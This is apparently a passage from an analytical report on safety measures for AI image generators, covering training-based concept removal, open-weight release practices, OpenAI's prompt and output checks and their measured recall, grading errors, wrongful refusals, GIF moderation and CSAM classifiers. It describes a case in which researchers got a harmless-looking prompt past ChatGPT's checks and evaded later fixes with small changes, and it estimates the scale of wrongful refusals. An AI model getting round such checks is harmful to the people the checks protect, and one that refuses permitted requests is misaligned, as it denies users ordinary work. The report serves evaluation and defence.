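| SafePatch | 7% | 24.9 | 31.5 |

SafePatch cut unsafe images by about three quarters with no measurable loss of quality. Its lead over ESD came mainly from content other than nudity. In a separate test, ESD removed 93% of nudity and SafePatch 94%, but on I2P's violence prompts 26% of ESD's images were unsafe, compared with 8% of SafePatch's. On a set of adversarial prompts about violence, 24% of SafePatch's images were still unsafe.

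These results come from a model released in 2022 and rely on automatic detectors, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge make mistakes. They also trained versions of SafePatch for two later models, where unsafe images fell to 1.5% and 0.8%. However, the reported starting rate for one of those models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, is 14.8% in this test and 24% in their main comparison, so the later results may cover a narrower range of content. SafePatch also slows image generation, and a user who has the files can detach it.

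### Why open-weight models need these methods most

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check every prompt and image, and fix those checks when they fail. A user who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any checks. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could easily disable it because the code was public. A developer also can't recall every copy if it finds a weakness after release. Safeguards in the weights are the only ones that stay with the model by default, but further training can weaken them.

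Open-weight models are also becoming easier to run and alter. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), Black Forest Labs announced an image model that runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. The release includes a base version intended for further training.

### What open-weight developers do before release

Black Forest Labs gives the most detailed account in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company says it filtered the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then trained them further in several rounds to resist producing abuse images and non-consensual intimate images from either text prompts or uploaded photos. It describes this training as "suppressing certain concepts" but does not name the method. Shakibania and colleagues cite FLUX.2 as an example of concept removal in a major release.

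The company hired Cinder, an outside testing firm, to attack the models at several stages of training. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, and people judged the images. Further training cut the number of successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The five released models had less than a tenth as many successful attacks as other popular open-weight models, and the smallest of the five had the fewest.

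This comparison is unusually useful because it tests the same models before and after safety training. But Black Forest Labs commissioned it and published only relative rates. If an early version had failed on half the prompts, a 77% cut would still leave failures on 11.5% of them, while a 98% cut would leave 1%. The company gives no figure for any loss of image quality from the training. It acknowledges that the test could not directly measure whether users could undo the safeguards by training the models further, although it expects this to be harder than with other models.

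Black Forest Labs' download page for *FLUX.2-dev*, the largest of these models, includes filters for prompts and finished images. The licence requires users to apply filters or review images by hand. The company may contact known users at random to check that they comply, but it has no practical way to check someone who runs the model privately. Two of the smaller FLUX.2 models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not require filters.

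Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, gives fewer details. Its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* says the company uses fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" before release, guided by red teaming. A LoRA is a small adapter of the kind Apple may use for its editing features. A safety LoRA protects a downloaded model only if the developer merges it into the main weights, because a user can leave out a separate file. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* also commits the company to releasing models only after training and evaluating them for child safety.

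Chinese companies make several of the main competing models. Cinder's comparison included models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 had the highest failure rate. The test, which a competitor paid for, shows how the model responded to attacks but not which precautions Tencent took before release.

### How open-weight models reach consumers

Many people use these developers' models without downloading anything. FLUX models power features in Adobe Photoshop and Picsart, according to Black Forest Labs (2026). Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that Canva, Meta and Microsoft also build on the firm's models, and that FLUX once made images for Grok. The design marketplace Envato had generated more than 51 million images with FLUX by June 2026, about a quarter of its total.

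One app may offer models from several developers. Picsart tested OpenAI's Images 2.6 before the model launched, according to Mediasat, and offers the open-weight Ideogram 4.0, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. The same request could meet different safeguards depending on which model the app uses. When an app company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it has to supply and maintain the checks outside the model. If it uses the developer's hosted service, the developer can apply its own checks. Black Forest Labs does this for its closed model FLUX.2 [pro], but lets app developers adjust some filters, such as the one for gore.

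### What closed products disclose

The makers of closed products publish much less about safeguards in the weights. Google mentions safeguards in training for Nano Banana 2 but, like Apple, gives no figures for their effect. OpenAI comes closest to doing so, reporting a 22% failure rate before blocking for Images 2.0 in standard mode. But it did not publish the rate for a version without safety training, so readers can't tell how much the training reduced it.

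Developers have a practical reason to test the whole system, because customers use the image model only with the checks around it. To measure the safeguards in the model's weights, a developer would have to switch off those checks and compare the finished model with an earlier version, as Black Forest Labs did. Outsiders can do neither with a closed product. Companies may also be reluctant to publish a high failure rate for a model that no customer can use without the checks.

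The separate figures would still be useful. Suppose one model produces forbidden images for 2% of test prompts and its checks catch half of them, while another produces them for 20% and its checks catch 95%. Both products fail on 1% of prompts, but if someone gets past the checks, the first fails on 2% and the second on 20%.

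## Checks on prompts, uploads and finished images

When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 22% of the images generated in standard mode broke the rules. Checks outside the image model caught most of these, so a user would have seen a forbidden image 0.9% of the time. OpenAI's system cards describe the checks in enough detail to follow a request through them and, for Images 2.0, to work out how much each one contributes.

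### OpenAI's checks in order

OpenAI first checks the request before it reaches the image model. In April 2026, OpenAI said that text classifiers did this. Such classifiers typically score text for each forbidden category. By September, OpenAI described "LLM-based policy checks", in which a large language model compares the request with the policy. A language model can take more context into account, and the company can change a rule by rewriting the policy instead of collecting examples and retraining a classifier, but it also tends to be slower and more expensive. OpenAI does not explain the change, which may be partly a change of wording, since a classifier can be a small language model.

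If the request passes, a second model checks everything about to enter the image model, including any photos the user uploaded, and stops the process if any of it breaks the content rules. OpenAI calls this monitor a safety reasoning model and trained it on text and pictures to reason about those rules.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of photo and prompt to catch malicious edits, though the April monitor already received both text and images. In September, OpenAI describes the monitor as trained to reason about both the rules and the intent behind a prompt, and the part about intent seems to be new.

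The same monitor then checks the finished picture. Only this output check can help when the prompt gives no hint of what the model will draw. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) describes one such case, in which the British security firm Mindgard found a harmless-looking prompt that specified no subject but led ChatGPT to make gory and sexualised pictures. The output check evidently failed as well.

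The prompt check can use information that the picture lacks. An image of an unfamiliar man in a police line-up looks like a film still, but the user may have identified him in the prompt as a neighbour. Stopping a request before the image is generated also saves computation.

### Review after the picture is made

OpenAI also checks past conversations for biological misuse, using human reviewers and reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology. These checks also draw on what the image monitor flagged. OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse. Human review seems to extend beyond biology. According to Nairametrics, OpenAI told the BBC that it combines automated systems with human review to identify and block harmful material.

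Later review cannot stop the first forbidden picture, but it can find patterns that a single request doesn't show. For example, someone might try 40 versions of a blocked prompt or spread a dangerous recipe across several innocent-looking diagrams. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how many accounts the company suspended or how much misuse the live checks missed, so outsiders can't tell how much the review adds.

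Apple probably cannot do the same. If its servers store no user data, as Apple says, its reviewers cannot read a conversation the next day or link blocked prompts from different days.

Apple does not draw this conclusion itself, and its promise still allows other safeguards. A guardrail model can check a request while the server processes it. A phone could count blocked prompts and restrict the feature without sending anything to Apple. Customers can also report bad results, and Apple says it uses their feedback to improve its tools. But none of these would let Apple's staff find someone who gets past the checks and tells no one. The promise therefore does rule out central review of what users make, and suspensions based on that review. In return, Apple's customers know that no employee will look through their family photos, which OpenAI cannot promise under its arrangement.

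Apple has published no figures for how well its live checks work on images, and Google's card for Nano Banana 2 has none either. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found that an earlier Google model, Nano Banana Pro, tended to alter risky prompts and draw something safer, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocked a request or let the forbidden image through. Microsoft's training data summary and xAI's developer guide, both discussed earlier, cover other subjects, so they can't be used to compare those companies' checks with OpenAI's.

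### How much each check catches

For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured the prompt check and the output check separately. It used an automated grader to check 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, which found 685 violations. For each violation, OpenAI determined whether the prompt check would have blocked the request and whether the output check would have blocked the image. The figures in this table are calculated from the published totals.

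| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The output check had a recall of 87.3%, the prompt check 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. The output check alone would have let through 87 forbidden images, and adding the prompt check stopped more than two thirds of them.

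Two checks help each other most when they fail on different images. If their failures were independent, meaning that a miss by one made a miss by the other no more or less likely, the share missed by both would be

(1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) = 0.029

or 2.9%, about 20 of the 685 violations. The actual figure was 27, or 3.9%. In the worst case, the prompt check would have failed on every image that the output check missed, and 87 would have got through. The two checks therefore work almost as well together as independent ones.

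The prompt and output checks seem to share a few blind spots. The prompt check caught 78% of the violations that the output check also caught, but only 69% of those that the output check missed. Some violations may be hard to recognise in any form, and both checks apply the same company's rules. However, the numbers are small, and chance alone could just about produce an overlap of this size.

In thinking mode, the model often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture, so the first run produced too few violations to measure recall well. OpenAI ran the same prompts again and ended up with 6,944 images, including 464 violations.

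| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violations the output check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations either check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations both missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected if failures were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed violations as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

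Here the number of misses, 58, is so close to the 56 expected from independent checks that there is no sign of overlap.

Both checks look much worse in thinking mode, yet almost the same share of images got through. The likely explanation is that in thinking mode the model draws something else when a prompt openly asks for something forbidden, so the remaining violations come from prompts whose purpose is harder to recognise. This would also explain why recall fell furthest for the prompt check. A check's recall depends on which violations it has to find, so it can fall even when the check stays the same and the product gets no worse.

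It also means the 87.5% may not hold if users find a way around safe completion. More violations would then reach the checks, probably including the blatant ones that they catch more easily in standard mode.

The card has no separate result for uploaded photos. It also doesn't include the number of harmless images, out of 2,427 in standard mode, that the two checks would have blocked, so readers can calculate the checks' recall but not their precision.

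### Images 2.5 by category

In the September card, OpenAI stopped reporting the prompt check and the output check separately, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for Images 2.5. It reported three outcomes instead: the model made a safe picture, the checks blocked the request or the picture, or an unsafe picture got through. The card does break the results down by category for both Images 2.5 models and Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

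The first three columns of figures in the table below give the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture getting through. The last column shows how often the checks intervened when Sunburst, the more detailed of the two new models, had not made a safe picture. It is calculated from the card's figures.

| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 | Blocked, as a share of blocked and unsafe (Sunburst) |
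|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% | 95% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% | 96% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% | 95% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% | 96% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% | 78% |
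| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% | 94% |

The last column may overstate how well the checks work. OpenAI counts any prompt that the checks stopped as a blocked outcome, and some of those prompts might have led to a harmless picture.

The checks worked better on sexual content than on wrongdoing. Sunburst made a safe picture for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts. The checks had to deal with nearly all the rest, and they stopped 99% of it. For wrongdoing, Sunburst made a safe picture 86.9% of the time, but the checks stopped only 78% of the remainder. Nudity is usually obvious in an image, whereas a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like any other diagram, with the harmful details in small text.

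OpenAI says the main new danger of Images 2.5 is more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events, but the table has no separate row for them. It groups fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to trick the model and requests based on images. Readers therefore can't tell whether the checks are getting better or worse at stopping deepfakes.

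Some of the percentages represent very few images. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, which would make the 2.56% for Images 2.0 a single image. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, which would mean one unsafe image from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0.

OpenAI tested the differences with McNemar's test, which suits a comparison of two systems on the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the systems had different outcomes, and measures whether these favour one system more often than chance would. For unsafe pictures that got through, no difference was statistically significant, either overall or in any category, so the fall from 1.64% to 1.09% might be due to chance.

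There is better evidence that the new models make fewer forbidden pictures in the first place. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, and both increases were statistically significant. OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons it made, but 12 of the 60 were significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

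### Comparing one card with the next

OpenAI has given failure rates for three generations of the product. The November figures come from Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news article about the Images 2.6 card.

| Card | Product | Forbidden images that got through |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Images 2.0, standard mode | 0.87% |
| April 2026 | Images 2.0, thinking mode | 0.84% |
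| September 2026 | Images 2.0 | 1.64% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Sunburst | 1.72% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Flare | 2.14% |

The test changed between cards, so the table doesn't show that the product's failure rate more than doubled in seven months. The April and September rates for Images 2.0 reveal the change, because they differ by more than chance would explain. A count of 27 failures in 3,112 images is consistent with a true rate between about 0.6% and 1.3%.

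The prompts may have become harder or the grader stricter. In April, OpenAI used the consensus of ten automated judgements to decide whether a picture was a violation. The September card does not describe how pictures were graded. It also does not specify whether Images 2.0 was running in standard or thinking mode, or whether the checks around it were the same as in April.

The November test used 3,077 prompts, so the two rates correspond to about 53 and 66 pictures. Both rates are more than 50% higher than the September rates for the equivalent 2.5 models. But OpenAI also compared the new models with the old ones in the November test, and Arab48 reports that the overall differences were not statistically significant. If Images 2.5 had scored the same as in September, the differences probably would have been significant, so the new test is likely harder than the old one.

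OpenAI's own comparisons thus provide no good evidence that the failure rate either rose or fell between Images 2.0 and Images 2.6.

The company could make the cards comparable by using the same few hundred prompts and the same version of the grader for every card, in addition to any new tests. It could keep those prompts secret.

### Errors in the grading and the choice of prompts

All these rates depend on an automated grader. When the grader wrongly judges a forbidden picture harmless, the test counts it as a safe result. Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes random errors, but if the grader consistently misjudges a kind of picture, all ten judgements will probably be wrong.

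Recall could be much lower if the grader missed violations. If it found only 90% of the true violations in the April test, there would be about 761 instead of 685, with 76 missing from the count. If the checks had caught those 76 as often as the others, recall would still be 96%. But the grader and the monitor are both AI models applying OpenAI's rules, and they may have the same weaknesses. If the checks had missed all 76, they would have missed 103 violations in total, and recall would fall to 86%.

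The grader can also make the product look worse than it is by flagging harmless pictures. OpenAI acknowledges in the September card that automated labels may contain errors, but neither that card nor the April one reports how often the grader's labels match people's. Checking a few hundred pictures by hand would give a reasonable estimate.

According to the April card, OpenAI also changed what it counts as harmful, judging pictures by their risk of real harm instead of matching them against a list of categories. For example, a nude in the style of a Renaissance painting might match a "nudity" category without posing much danger. The new approach is probably closer to what the public cares about, but it involves more judgement and makes comparisons with older results unreliable.

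Another weakness of a fixed set of prompts is that developers can improve their score on it without making the product safer against other prompts. After the BBC contacted OpenAI about the prompt Mindgard found, the company added safeguards against it, but the researchers got around them with small changes, as Nairametrics reported. A test containing only the original prompt would have shown the problem as solved.

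The 0.9% rate comes from adversarial prompts, so it can't be applied to all 4 billion images a week. To estimate the real rate, OpenAI would have to grade a random sample of the pictures its customers make. It says it has studied how harms occur in actual use, which suggests it has some of the data, but neither card gives a rate.

### Wrongful refusals

A generator that refused everything would get a perfect score on unsafe pictures in all of these tests, because every prompt is meant to produce a violation. To detect wrongful refusals, a developer also needs prompts that the rules allow. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 for GPT-4o's image generator, but the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no equivalent figure.

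OpenAI still measures this for its language models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over the previous model in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. This means the model improved on at least one of these measures without getting worse on the other. The published results for Images 2.5 cover only one of the two measures, so they cannot support a similar claim.

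Even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people, since most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the checks catch 96% of violations but also block 0.7% of permitted requests, the rate for GPT-4o's generator on prompts meant to reflect real use. Out of 100,000 requests, the checks would correctly block 96 and wrongly block 699, so about seven in eight refusals would be wrongful. At 4 billion requests a week, that would mean about 28 million wrongful refusals a week. The share of violations is invented and the 0.7% comes from an older product, so the result gives only a sense of scale.

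Refusals can also offend people. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave the example of earlier models refusing to "make this person heavier", which implied there was something offensive about being heavy, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Celebrity Deepfakes Are Going Viral*.

Jang made a broader case for permissive rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post written when OpenAI launched the GPT-4o generator. Jang argued that people who set policy tend to require everyday benefits to be justified against hypothetical disasters. In Jang's view, they undervalue small moments of humour and connection and never see the ideas that a ban prevented.

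This argument works well for requests to make someone look heavier or to draw a gory film poster, where a wrongful refusal mostly affects the person making the picture. It is weaker for pictures of other people. A woman whose classmate turns her photo into a nude gets no benefit from a permissive rule, and the harm to her is real. A developer can reasonably accept many wrongful refusals to protect her, but far fewer when screening film posters. Outsiders would need current rates of wrongful refusals for each category of content to judge whether OpenAI strikes that balance well.

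### Biological and cybersecurity tests

After a bioweapons expert judged that a few pictures from Images 2.0 might help a novice, OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy. The monitor applies this policy to all of the image model's inputs and outputs, and generation stops if any image violates the policy.

To test the monitor on this policy, OpenAI assembled 772 images that fell into the biological risk category. It reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of the system that monitors text for biological risk, but did not give the rates for either system. OpenAI must have used some harmless images to calculate precision, because violations alone could show how many the monitor misses but not how often it blocks an ordinary biology diagram. It did not say whether those harmless images were among the 772. In the September card, OpenAI repeated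 the claim for Images 2.5 without giving the size of the test set.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced the expert review with questions from its language-model tests, which the image model answered inside a picture. OpenAI graded only the final answer. The advantages are that the questions have known answers, and the results don't depend on one expert's opinion and can be compared with its language models' scores.

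The new method measures the model's knowledge of biology, but an image may be dangerous for other reasons. A drawing that shows how to connect pieces of laboratory equipment might help a novice more than a paragraph would, even if the model can't answer a difficult biology question. Having to draw the answer could also lower the score, since a model may work out the right result and then misdraw a digit. The expert review was better suited to find useful diagrams, although the card does not report how many pictures the expert saw or how many seemed dangerous. Because the two methods work so differently, OpenAI was sensible to keep its biological precautions even though both Images 2.5 models scored below its threshold for high capability.

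In April, the company argued that an image model poses no meaningful risk of large-scale cyberattacks because it cannot write and run code. By September, it was testing the image models on cybersecurity questions as well. It still uses a version of the April argument for AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks.

### Animations

Users can make GIFs, which are short looping animations, with Images 2.6. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) suggests animating a brand's mascot or a product photo. Mediasat explains that the model draws a sheet of frames, which then play one after another.

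A GIF can break the rules even if every frame is acceptable. For example, each frame may show two fully clothed people standing close together, but their movement may imitate sex. Single letters in successive frames can also spell out a slur. According to Arab48's account of the Images 2.6 card, OpenAI added controls specifically for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. Arab48 does not describe the controls or give a separate failure rate for GIFs.

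Checking frames one at a time has another drawback. If a check wrongly blocks a share f of harmless pictures and a GIF has n frames, the chance of blocking a harmless GIF can be as high as

1 − (1 − f)^n

when errors on different frames are independent. With f at 0.7% and 16 frames, this is 10.6%. The real figure would be lower, because frames of the same GIF look much alike and the check would tend to make the same decision about all of them. A monitor that looked at the whole sheet would avoid this problem and could take account of the order of the frames, but it would still have to infer the movement from a set of small still pictures.

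Arab48 reports that users can also change a GIF's speed and edit individual frames after the model has made it, so the version they share may differ from the one that passed the output check. Changing one frame can change the meaning of the whole sequence, so checking only the edited frame would not be enough.

*ChatGPT Can Now Turn Photos Into Animated GIFs With Images 2.6*, by Ticong, reports that ChatGPT cannot yet edit an animated GIF that a user uploads, so OpenAI does not have to judge edits to other people's animations. But users can upload a photograph and describe how it should move. The checks before generation then have to predict from the photograph and description what a real person will appear to do.

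## Preventing sexual images of children

OpenAI measures its checks on violence or adult nudity by getting its image model to produce forbidden pictures and counting how many would reach a user. Doing the same with sexual images of children could be a crime, even for a safety team. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in most countries. In Britain and the United States, the law also covers realistic computer-generated images.

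The ban also limits who can build a detector. When OpenAI built classifiers for its DALL·E 2 training data, its staff collected the first few hundred examples themselves. But to build a classifier for CSAM, a company has to work with one of the few organisations that may lawfully hold the images.

### Known images and new ones

A company that accepts uploads can compare the hash of each one with the hashes of known abuse images. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, the company needs both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of hashes, and some suppliers provide only one. NCMEC, the US reporting clearinghouse, offers a separate list for AI-generated material, so matching can also catch someone who uploads a known AI-generated image to alter it. But matching is almost useless for checking a picture the generator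 has just made.

Detecting new pictures requires a classifier. A developer can combine two ordinary detectors, one for children and one for nudity, neither of which has to be trained on illegal images. But if each detects 90% of its targets and their errors are independent, the pair detects only 81% of the pictures that contain both. The pair would also flag a toddler in the bath and miss a clothed child in a sexual pose. A classifier trained on real abuse images can learn these distinctions.

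Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, and Google already offered classifiers that detect new abuse images, but customers had little evidence of how well such tools worked. François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that organisations routinely gave up on child-safety tools because they could not evaluate them.

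App developers may also wrongly assume that OpenAI's general moderation tool checks images for sexual content involving minors. The tool has a category for such content, but it covers only text. OpenAI warns developers that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new CSAM classifier, which it offers free to organisations it has vetted. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. The model card was the first for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes free safety software, had campaigned for such cards and connected the classifier to its own review tool at launch.

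Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the classifier gives each image risk scores, which reviewers use to decide what to look at first. A separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators determine whether there is a real child to find. This classifier is different from the one OpenAI described in 2025, which only detects whether an uploaded photo shows a child.

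OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with NCMEC's help, on access-controlled data from past cases. The examples were real, but included only abuse that somebody had already found and reported. The card also covers how OpenAI handled duplicates. Abuse images often circulate in series and in altered copies, and near-copies of training images in the test set would make the classifier look better than it is.

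The card defines the categories the classifier uses, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that the field lacks common standards. Laws also differ. Britain bans possession of many sexual drawings of children, while the United States deals with drawings mainly through its obscenity laws. Two classifiers with the same recall may therefore detect different kinds of content.

#### Performance across groups

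OpenAI broke down its results by the children's estimated age, race and sex. The main signal missed about 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups. Abusive images tagged as showing Black children were therefore two and a half to four times as likely to be missed.

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this holds outside the test only if the test images resemble real ones. They also object to the labels, because US racial categories do not measure appearance. The gap still matters despite these caveats. A lower threshold would catch more of the missed images but would also flag more innocent pictures of everyone, so improving the training data is probably the better remedy. OpenAI depends on other organisations for that data. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's image database, may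 have different gaps, but their makers have published no comparable figures.

The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. The lack of video testing matters more now that ChatGPT can make GIFs.

#### What 48% fewer flags means

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

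If the number of abusive images flagged stays the same and the total number flagged falls to 52% of what it was, then

new precision = old precision / 0.52 ≈ 1.92 × old precision

This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. We cannot tell how good either tool is from the relative improvement alone. The table shows three possibilities for every 1,000 images the old tool flagged.

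| Old precision | Abusive images found by each tool | New precision | False alarms, old tool | False alarms, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10% | 950 | 470 |
| 20% | 200 | 38% | 800 | 320 |
| 50% | 500 | 96% | 500 | 20 |

The old tool's precision can't have been much above 52%, because otherwise the new tool would have found more abusive images than it flagged, which is impossible. So about half or more of the old tool's flags on these uploads were false alarms. With 480 fewer images to check per 1,000, reviewers see less disturbing material and have more time for the remaining images.

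The comparison gives no figure for recall, so both tools may find nearly all the abusive uploads or only half of them. They may also find different ones, in which case running both would catch more. To measure recall directly, OpenAI would have to review a random sample of the images that neither tool flagged. If one upload in 100,000 were abusive, reviewers would look at about 100,000 images for each abusive one they found.

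Three companies that tested the classifier early gave more concrete figures. At fal, which runs image and video models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a measure of precision. The moderation company SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The video generation company invideo AI banned users in one in four flagged cases, a figure that depends partly on how strict it is about bans.

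Other companies shouldn't expect to match fal's 72% precision, because precision depends on how common abusive images are, as it does for training-data filters. A classifier that finds 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 has a precision of 99.9% when half the test images are abusive, but only 46% when one upload in 1,000 is. OpenAI discusses this difference between test and live results in the card, and also calls for shared, independent tests of all such tools. ROOST has begun its own research into their accuracy.

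#### Warnings in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced a new response to suspicious requests the same day in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When ChatGPT flags an attempt to find or create abuse material, it now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. The warning explains the harm and directs the user to specialist services that help people change their behaviour. Repeated violations can lead to longer pauses, closure of the account and a report to the authorities.

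OpenAI developed the warnings with advice from groups including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. A warning might reach someone who would simply move to another product after a ban. But an innocent user flagged by mistake now loses access for a day and faces an alarming accusation, so precision matters to customers as well as reviewers.

### The Safety by Design commitments

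In April 2024, ten companies promised to protect children at every stage of making and running a generative model. Thorn led the effort with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with technology's effects on society. OpenAI (2024) listed the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Stability AI and itself.

The ten signatories therefore included most of the large American image developers, as well as Civitai, a site where people share altered versions of open-weight image models. Apple, Midjourney and xAI were not among the ten. xAI's Grok generator later produced sexualised images of minors. Black Forest Labs launched a few months after the signing.

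The promises follow the life of a model:

- During development, companies agreed to source training data responsibly, remove abuse material from it, report what they confirm, and stress-test the model repeatedly.
- They agreed to release a model only after training and evaluating it for child safety.
- After release, they agreed to remove new AI-generated abuse images from their platforms and to invest in research on better defences.

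Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) also includes monitoring prompts and scanning finished images in its second stage. The commitments are voluntary, and their wording leaves much to each company's discretion. "Evaluated for child safety" could mean thousands of tests or a few dozen, and there is no required passing score.

The signatories also agreed to publish progress updates every year. Some have since published mainly descriptions of safeguards and counts of reports to NCMEC, as in Stability AI's annual report and Amazon's letter about its training-data scan. In September 2025, OpenAI described cleaning its training data, using hash matching and a Thorn classifier, and reporting to NCMEC.

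OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, according to a letter from the company published by US Senator Jeanne Shaheen. At the time, it was using Thorn's software to detect abuse images that users tried to upload to its image tools. Thorn had also helped draft the promises OpenAI signed, and this dual role is a reason for someone else to check whether the signatories keep them.

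Companies outside the original group publish similar accounts. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes hash matching and a classifier for everything users upload, followed by human review of every flag. Runway sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025.

These counts can't be used to rank the companies. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or one picture, and that it counts supplementary reports too. A rise in reports may mean more abuse, more customers or a better detector. A company that reports nothing may not be looking for abuse. According to ROOST, thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing.

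### The legal obstacle to testing

The law makes it hard to fully keep a promise to stress-test a model for child safety. In Britain, it is an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, the latter meaning a computer-made image that looks like a photograph. A tester who gets a model to generate such an image may be committing this offence, whatever the reason for the test.

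US federal law similarly covers computer-generated images that can't be told apart from photographs of a real child, and altered pictures of identifiable children. It offers a defence to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement. That might protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but testing an image generator would take hundreds of prompts, and the defence doesn't cover producing images.

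Testing a classifier is easier, since NCMEC already holds abuse images lawfully and can help a company run its software on them. To test a generator directly, someone has to make new ones. Developers and auditors therefore use indirect methods:

- They can send a forbidden request to the prompt check with the image model disconnected. This measures whether the check blocks the words, but not what the model would have drawn.
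- They can test separately whether a model draws adult nudity and whether it draws children. A model that can do only one of these is probably safer, but the test does not show how easily another model combines the two.
- They can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses.

In its card for Images 2.0, OpenAI mentions several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors. Its table of results for Images 2.5 has no separate row for sexual images of children, so readers can't tell how often the checks would miss such images.

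In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images. Authorised testers would not be committing an offence. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

In the United States, OpenAI set out its policy ideas in its *Child Protection Blueprint* in April 2026. The paper includes a statement from NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, welcoming companies' efforts to design tools with "safeguards built in from the start". As a company policy paper, it gives testers no legal protection.

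Authorised testing creates new abuse images, some of which may resemble real children, and someone usually has to look at them. The files could leak, and a person with bad motives might seek authorisation. Strict limits on who tests, where the computers are and how soon the images are deleted would reduce these risks. Without testing, developers release a model without knowing whether it can produce such images and leave users to find out. This is a strong argument for allowing a few tightly controlled tests before the release of open-weight models, which developers cannot recall.

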